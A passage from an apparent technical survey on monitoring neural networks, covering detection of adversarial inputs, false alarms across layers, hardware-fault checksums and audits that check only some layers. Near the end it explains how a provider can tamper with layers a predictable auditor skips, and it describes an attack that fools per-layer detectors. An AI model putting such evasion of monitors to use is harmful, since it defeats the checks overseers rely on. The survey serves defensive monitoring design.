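An adversarial input is harder to detect because the attacker chooses it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detection has a smaller advantage over classification than it seems to, even though a monitor only has to raise an alarm, not find the right answer.

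A detector is robust at distance ε if it classifies the original input correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right answer or raises an alarm. Tramèr uses any such detector to build a classifier that always answers and is right for alterations of up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered input. If it accepts the input, use its answer.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all inputs within ε/2 of the altered one for an input that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that input.

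Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the original is 10 and ε is 4. An attacker changes the 10 to 12, and the detector raises an alarm. The classifier then searches from 10 to 14. It will find an accepted input because the original is in that range. Any input it finds is within 4 of the original, and every input the detector accepts within that distance gets a correct answer.

The construction uses only the detector's verdicts, so it applies equally to a monitor that reads the input and one that reads every layer. The construction also needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), and the usual way of measuring an adversarial patch does not obey it.

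Searching all nearby images is far too slow to be practical. Tramèr also argues, without proof, that classifiers seem to lack robustness because they lack training data, not computing time. The construction needs no extra data, so a claim to detect alterations of size ε should be as surprising as a claim to classify correctly under alterations of size ε/2.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the results of 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One was NIC, the monitor that checks pairs of layers. Its published results on small colour images implied a classifier with at least 96% accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, while the best actual classifier reached 85%. A detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance implied 81% for larger changes, compared with 59% for the best actual classifier.

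For most of these detectors, Tramèr had to assume that the attacks their developers tried were the worst possible. The comparison therefore shows that NIC's measured detection rates are unlikely to hold for every alteration of the same size, but not that the measurements are wrong. In general, detection rates fall when an attacker optimises inputs against the monitor.

Results for methods with proven guarantees closely match the theorem. One classifier was provably robust on 39% of images to perturbations of up to 4/255, which implies a detector that is robust on 39% at 8/255. An actual detector with such a proof achieved 37%.

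Later papers question how widely the result applies. Tramèr's measure does not penalise alarms on altered inputs, however small the alteration. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) adds a penalty for these alarms, because a system that rejects every slightly changed image has little use.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the detector is fixed before the attack. Its defence also trains on the unlabelled inputs it has to judge, including altered ones. In theory, combining this training with alarms can withstand alterations three times as large as the training alone can, although the method may fail to find a suitable model. In experiments, it was robust on 73.9% of small colour images at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier. The 73.9% counts an alarm on an altered image as a success, so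 the real advantage is unclear. Retraining for each new batch would also be too slow for most runtime monitors.

The second argument, about computing time, is also disputed. The October 2026 revision of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that a defence which does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed published model. This is evidence that computing time can improve robustness, but the proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and does not show how much a practical image classifier would gain.

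### Neuron coverage and faulty behaviour

Software testing offers more direct evidence on how closely activations relate to faults. Testers of ordinary programs measure how much of the code their tests run. This is uninformative for most neural networks, because nearly every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. On three digit-recognition networks, the standard set of 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. Later measures divide the range of values each neuron took during training into sections, or count the neurons that tests push beyond that range.

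Most studies have found little sign that test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults, as they would if coverage tracked faulty behaviour. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the limited correlation stated in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed and rarely found a significant positive correlation.

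Some evidence supports the other side. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that, in every model examined, tests covering more of the network's critical pathways failed more often. It used synthetic inputs designed to activate particular neurons, so the result may not apply to ordinary images. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) discusses an earlier finding that coverage-driven tests uncover fewer defects than tests that follow the network's gradients (the directions in which small changes affect the output most). But retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had found, so the two methods seem to find different problems.

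The prosthesis study compared coverage measures by how well they guided a search for unsafe pulses. The program changed images at random, for example by rotating or blurring them, and kept those that increased coverage for further use. Downing and colleagues tried five neuron-coverage measures and six of their own, most of which were based on the network's outputs, and gave each the same running time. Two of the output-based measures did best on a combined score for the number and variety of violations. Variety matters because a search can inflate its count with thousands of slightly different versions of one bad image.

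The result favours monitoring outputs, but the comparison was not entirely even. The team tuned the settings for its own measures in pilot runs but took the settings for the neuron-coverage measures from earlier work.

Two of the five neuron-coverage measures count activations outside the range seen in training, which a box monitor also checks for. These two measures' weaker results suggest that such activations predict unsafe outputs poorly, at least in these networks. The evidence is indirect because coverage describes a whole set of tests, while a box monitor checks one input at a time and usually has separate ranges for each class.

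## Whether to check every layer or only some

Proving that a whole run was exact requires an execution check on every transition. Engineers who don't need that proof can check only some layers, which saves money and reduces false alarms. They can also cite experiments in which faults in some parts of a model did far more harm than faults in others. Supporters of full coverage answer that faults and attacks can also occur in the unchecked layers.

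### The cost of watching 80 layers

Llama-3.3-70B has 80 blocks, and each outputs 8,192 activations per token. In a 16-bit format, an activation takes up two bytes, so storing every block's output takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.31 MB per token

or 1.31 GB per 1,000 tokens. A single block's output takes up 16 KB per token. A server that processes 1,000 tokens a second would fill 113 TB a day, even without the numbers computed inside each block.

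Few monitors need to store every block's full output. A monitor that reduces each output to one 16-bit score and discards the rest stores only 160 bytes per token. Full storage is mainly useful to an auditor who wants to re-examine a run later.

The amount of computation a check needs varies much more. A linear probe on every block would add about 655,000 multiplications per token to the model's 70 billion, or 0.001%. A cryptographic proof can take more than 70 times as much GPU time as the model, so checking only half of the layers would save a lot of GPU time.

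A monitor that runs on another processor must copy the activations out of the GPU. Gao found that copying one layer's activations slowed a batch by less than 0.1%, but copying 80 layers moves 80 times as much data. A check that stays on the GPU can still add memory traffic. Huang and colleagues point out that checksums need extra memory accesses, while a language model already spends much of its time waiting for memory.

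Finally, every alarm needs a response. Repeating one multiplication takes almost no compute, but blocking a request disrupts the customer's work, and human review takes up a reviewer's time. More checks produce more false alarms, which add to this burden.

### How false alarms add up

If n independent tests each have a false-positive rate of p, the share of sound inputs that raise at least one alarm is

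1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 80 independent tests each have a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 55%. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each test can have a rate of only about 0.013%. By the formula that Gao used, which requires 59 safe cases for a 5% limit, an engineer would need about 24,000 safe cases to set a threshold that strict.

The stricter threshold also misses more errors. Suppose a layer's score follows a bell curve on sound inputs, and an error raises it by three standard deviations. The test on that layer detects 75% of such errors at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only about 25% at 0.013%. An error that shows up in only one layer is therefore harder to find when the allowed false positives are divided among 80 layers, unless the engineer knew in advance which layer to watch.

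This problem affects resemblance checks, most property checks, and execution checks that need a tolerance. It does not affect exact execution checks, because they never raise an alarm on a correct result.

The figures above assume that false alarms at different layers are independent. With a 1% rate at each of 80 layers, the overall rate could range from 1%, if the false alarms always occurred on the same inputs, to 80%, if they never did. The blocks of a transformer all add to the same residual stream, so false alarms at neighbouring layers will probably often overlap, and a limit of 0.013% per test would then be stricter than necessary. But engineers can't assume this overlap. When NIC combined its check on single layers with its check on pairs, the false-positive rate was the sum of the two separate rates.

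### Combining the layers into one test

Statisticians have the same problem whenever they run many tests at once. They usually start with the p-value, the share of sound inputs whose scores are at least as unusual as the new input's. A monitor can estimate it by counting sound examples. If 4 of 999 score at least as high as the new input, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.5%. P-values put all layers on the same scale, even if their raw scores have very different ranges.

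*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) merges the layers' p-values into one score. One option, Fisher's method, multiplies the p-values together. Two layers with p-values of 5% each then give a combined value of 1.7%, which is correct if the layers are independent. If the second layer only repeats the first, the correct value is still 5%. The other option, the harmonic mean, is meant for dependent tests and gives 5% here.

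Raghuram and colleagues run the whole detector on sound inputs and set one threshold to give the chosen overall false-positive rate. This corrects for correlation even when the formula for combining p-values ignores it. The detector can also include a p-value for every pair of layers, but they consider this inefficient beyond a few tens of layers. A network with 80 layers has 3,160 pairs, while testing only neighbouring layers would take 79.

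A method with a proven limit on false alarms comes from Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They sort the K p-values from smallest to largest and raise an alarm if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most

α i / (K C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

Here α is the overall false-positive rate the engineer will accept. The sum of fractions keeps the limit valid however the layers' scores depend on one another. The factor 1 + ε allows for the chance that the sound examples are unrepresentative.

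With four layers, α = 10% and ε = 1, the four limits are 0.6%, 1.2%, 1.8% and 2.4%. Suppose the p-values are 0.9%, 1.1%, 20% and 40%. The smallest exceeds its limit, but the second smallest is below its limit of 1.2%, so the monitor raises an alarm. Neither of these layers would have triggered the alarm alone. For 80 layers, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/80 is about 5, so the method is more lenient than dividing the budget equally only when at least five layers look unusual.

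The table shows the detection rates Magesh and colleagues measured at a 10% false-positive rate on a ResNet-34 trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. The last column combines the Mahalanobis distance at five layers, five scores for how features vary together, and one score from the final output.

| Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis, one layer | Mahalanobis, five layers | All 11 scores |
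|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 82.77% | 87.92% | 97.13% |
| ImageNet | 85.45% | 96.90% | 97.03% |
| LSUN | 90.97% | 98.11% | 98.00% |
| iSUN | 89.99% | 97.24% | 97.67% |

Using five layers instead of one raised detection by 5 to 11 points. The fourth layer was more useful for house numbers, and the second, third and fifth were more useful for the other images. An engineer could not have picked the best layer without knowing what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

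How the scores were combined mattered less. Summing the five layers' scores for how features vary together, as an earlier detector did, came within half a point of the controlled test on the same scores. The controlled test's main advantage is therefore its guarantee, which depends on new sound inputs resembling the examples used to set it up. A false-positive rate of 10% would also be too high for most operators.

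### Where hardware faults do the most harm

Huang and colleagues measured how much the location of a hardware fault matters in a language model. Their June 2026 study covers Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B on 13 tests of reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming. In each trial, they flipped one bit, either in an activation (a computation fault) or in a stored weight (a memory fault). The models always picked the most probable token, so any change in an answer came from the fault. The main experiments repeated each question ten times per setting, with the fault in a random place.

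Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.2 points on the reasoning tests and 5.0 points on the mathematics and programming tests. In multiple-choice tests, computation faults did the most harm when they occurred during the first token, because that token is usually the answer. Later faults had almost no effect.

One experiment compared layers by moving the same kind of fault from block to block. Without faults, Phi answered 85.2% of a set of science questions correctly. Faults in its first 29 blocks lowered this to between 81.3% and 82.2%, and faults in its last three blocks lowered it to between 80.2% and 80.4%. The other models also lost the most accuracy when the fault was in the last three or four blocks.

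A fault in one of Phi's last three blocks caused a loss of about 5 points, compared with 3 to 4 points for a fault in an earlier block. If faults are equally frequent in all blocks, the last three account for about an eighth of the total loss, so protecting them alone would prevent little of that loss.

Huang and colleagues conclude that later layers correct many errors, and that faults near the end do more harm because few layers remain to correct them. But they report accuracies, not how often an error disappeared. With random computation faults at the first token, Phi's score on the science questions fell from 85.2% to 81.8%, so on balance it kept about 96% of its correct answers. That figure also reflects bit flips too small to matter in any layer, so it does not show how much the later layers corrected.

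The differences within a block were larger. In the last block, a fault in the multiplication that ends the feed-forward part lowered the score on a set of yes-or-no questions by 7 to 10 points. The multiplication that begins that part was the least sensitive. In Phi, it expands 3,072 numbers to 16,384, and Huang and colleagues argue that the expansion dilutes an error while the later reduction concentrates it. A simpler explanation may be that the results of the last multiplication go straight into the residual stream, while a wrong result from the first is only one of thousands of inputs to the next step.

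### Protecting only the sensitive multiplications

Based on these results, Huang and colleagues put checksums only on multiplications that keep or reduce the number of activations, such as the last ones in the attention and feed-forward parts. This recovered between 80.0% (programming on Gemma) and 90.3% (mathematical word problems on Phi) of the accuracy lost to faults. The protected multiplications make up 31 to 32% of the arithmetic that full protection would cover.

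These percentages measure recovered accuracy rather than the share of faults detected, so a fault that leaves the answer correct does not count. The overhead figure is a share of arithmetic, not measured running time. Full checksums slow a model by about 6 to 13%, so selective protection might save 4 to 9 percentage points if running time fell in proportion. For an operator who can tolerate the full slowdown, that is a modest saving in exchange for leaving 10 to 20% of the lost accuracy unrecovered.

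Another of their methods checks only the first token the model generates, rather than only some layers. The model computes that token twice, each time through every layer, and starts again if the two results differ. This identified 82.2% of the faults that lowered accuracy, and the first token took only 3.4% longer to appear. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the key-value cache, which both computations read.

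Running the multiplication that ends each feed-forward part in 8-bit integers, which recover better from bit flips, raised Phi's accuracy under faults on the science questions from 81.8% to 83.0%. It also lowered fault-free accuracy from 85.2% to 84.4%, so the change raises average accuracy only if more than 39% of runs contain a fault. Real hardware faults are far rarer than that.

### Choosing layers by Fisher information

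An auditor who checks cryptographic proofs has more to gain from skipping layers. For audits with a limited budget, Wang suggests choosing the layers with the highest Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. The score for layer ℓ is

I_ℓ = tr(F_ℓ) / |θ_ℓ|

where tr(F_ℓ) adds up the Fisher information of the layer's individual weights and |θ_ℓ| is their number. On GPT-2, the ranking closely matched the damage done by adding random noise to the weights, with a rank correlation of up to 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match).

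The table shows how much of each model's total sensitivity an auditor covers by checking half of the layers:

| Model | Layers | Highest Fisher scores | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 64.7% | 54.3% |
| TinyLlama | 22 | 86.0% | 79.3% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 62.4% | 50.6% |

The average advantage over random choice is 9.6 percentage points, but the figures for random choice are odd. If sensitivity adds up over the layers, a random half of them should cover 50% of the total on average. The 79.3% for TinyLlama therefore suggests that the experiment used too few random draws. Compared with the expected 50%, the advantage would be about 21 points.

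An auditor who checks only some layers gives up the full guarantee, because the provider can commit to any output for a layer whose proof nobody checks. Covering 65% of the sensitivity therefore doesn't provide 65% of the guarantee. Wang presents the method as a way to save effort, not as a security claim.

### What an attacker can do with the unchecked layers

If the auditor always checks the half of the layers with the highest Fisher scores, a provider can compute the same scores from the model's weights and work out which layers the auditor will never check. Keeping the choice secret until the provider has committed to its activations does not prevent this.

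Choosing layers at random keeps an attacker from knowing which ones will go unchecked. If an auditor checks half of the layers, a uniform random choice gives each layer a 50% chance of being checked, and no rule can give every layer more. A rule that favours sensitive layers must give some others less, and an attacker who knows the rule will tamper with those. Wang also describes a random choice weighted by Fisher information, which gives every layer with a non-zero score some chance of a check. This weighting makes sense if tampering with insensitive layers does little harm, but a layer's sensitivity to random noise is a poor guide to the effect of a deliberately designed change.

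Sensitivity rankings can also change. The rank correlations between Wang's Fisher rankings on different text collections range from 0.55 to 0.95. Wang calls the rankings stable, but 0.55 is a loose match. When Huang and colleagues corrupted Phi's key-value cache, its accuracy on the science questions was 82.5% for faults in layer 8 and 73.3% for those in layer 9. The pattern differed between tasks and models. An engineer who relies on such a ranking should therefore measure it again for each new model, and probably after fine-tuning.

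An attacker can get past resemblance checks even when they cover every layer. Raghuram and colleagues designed an attack on detectors that compare an input with its nearest neighbours at each layer. The attack adds up the neighbours from all layers and alters the image until more of them belong to the wrong class. Their own detector outperformed the others in almost every adversarial test, including most of those with this attack, but the attacker had only partial knowledge of how that detector worked.

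### Failures for which partial checking is enough

Partial checking works well for failures that recur or affect many layers, such as a defective chip or the substitution of a smaller model. Suppose the checks cover 31% of a defective chip's work and catch every error there. If the errors are spread evenly across the chip's work, the chance of missing ten in a row is 2.4%. Once a check detects an error, the operator can replace the chip, although some wrong answers may already have reached users.

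An operator who cares only about average quality can leave multiplications unprotected if errors in them have little effect on the output. A probe for a specific hazard needs only one layer in which the model represents that hazard. To detect unfamiliar inputs, checking a few layers at different depths is a reasonable compromise, because a single layer misses too many of them and each additional layer uses some of the false alarms the operator can tolerate.

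Every transition needs to be checked when a single wrong one matters, as with sabotage or a bit flip that won't recur for a later check to catch. The same is true when a customer needs evidence that a particular answer came from the specified computation, for example in a medical or legal dispute.
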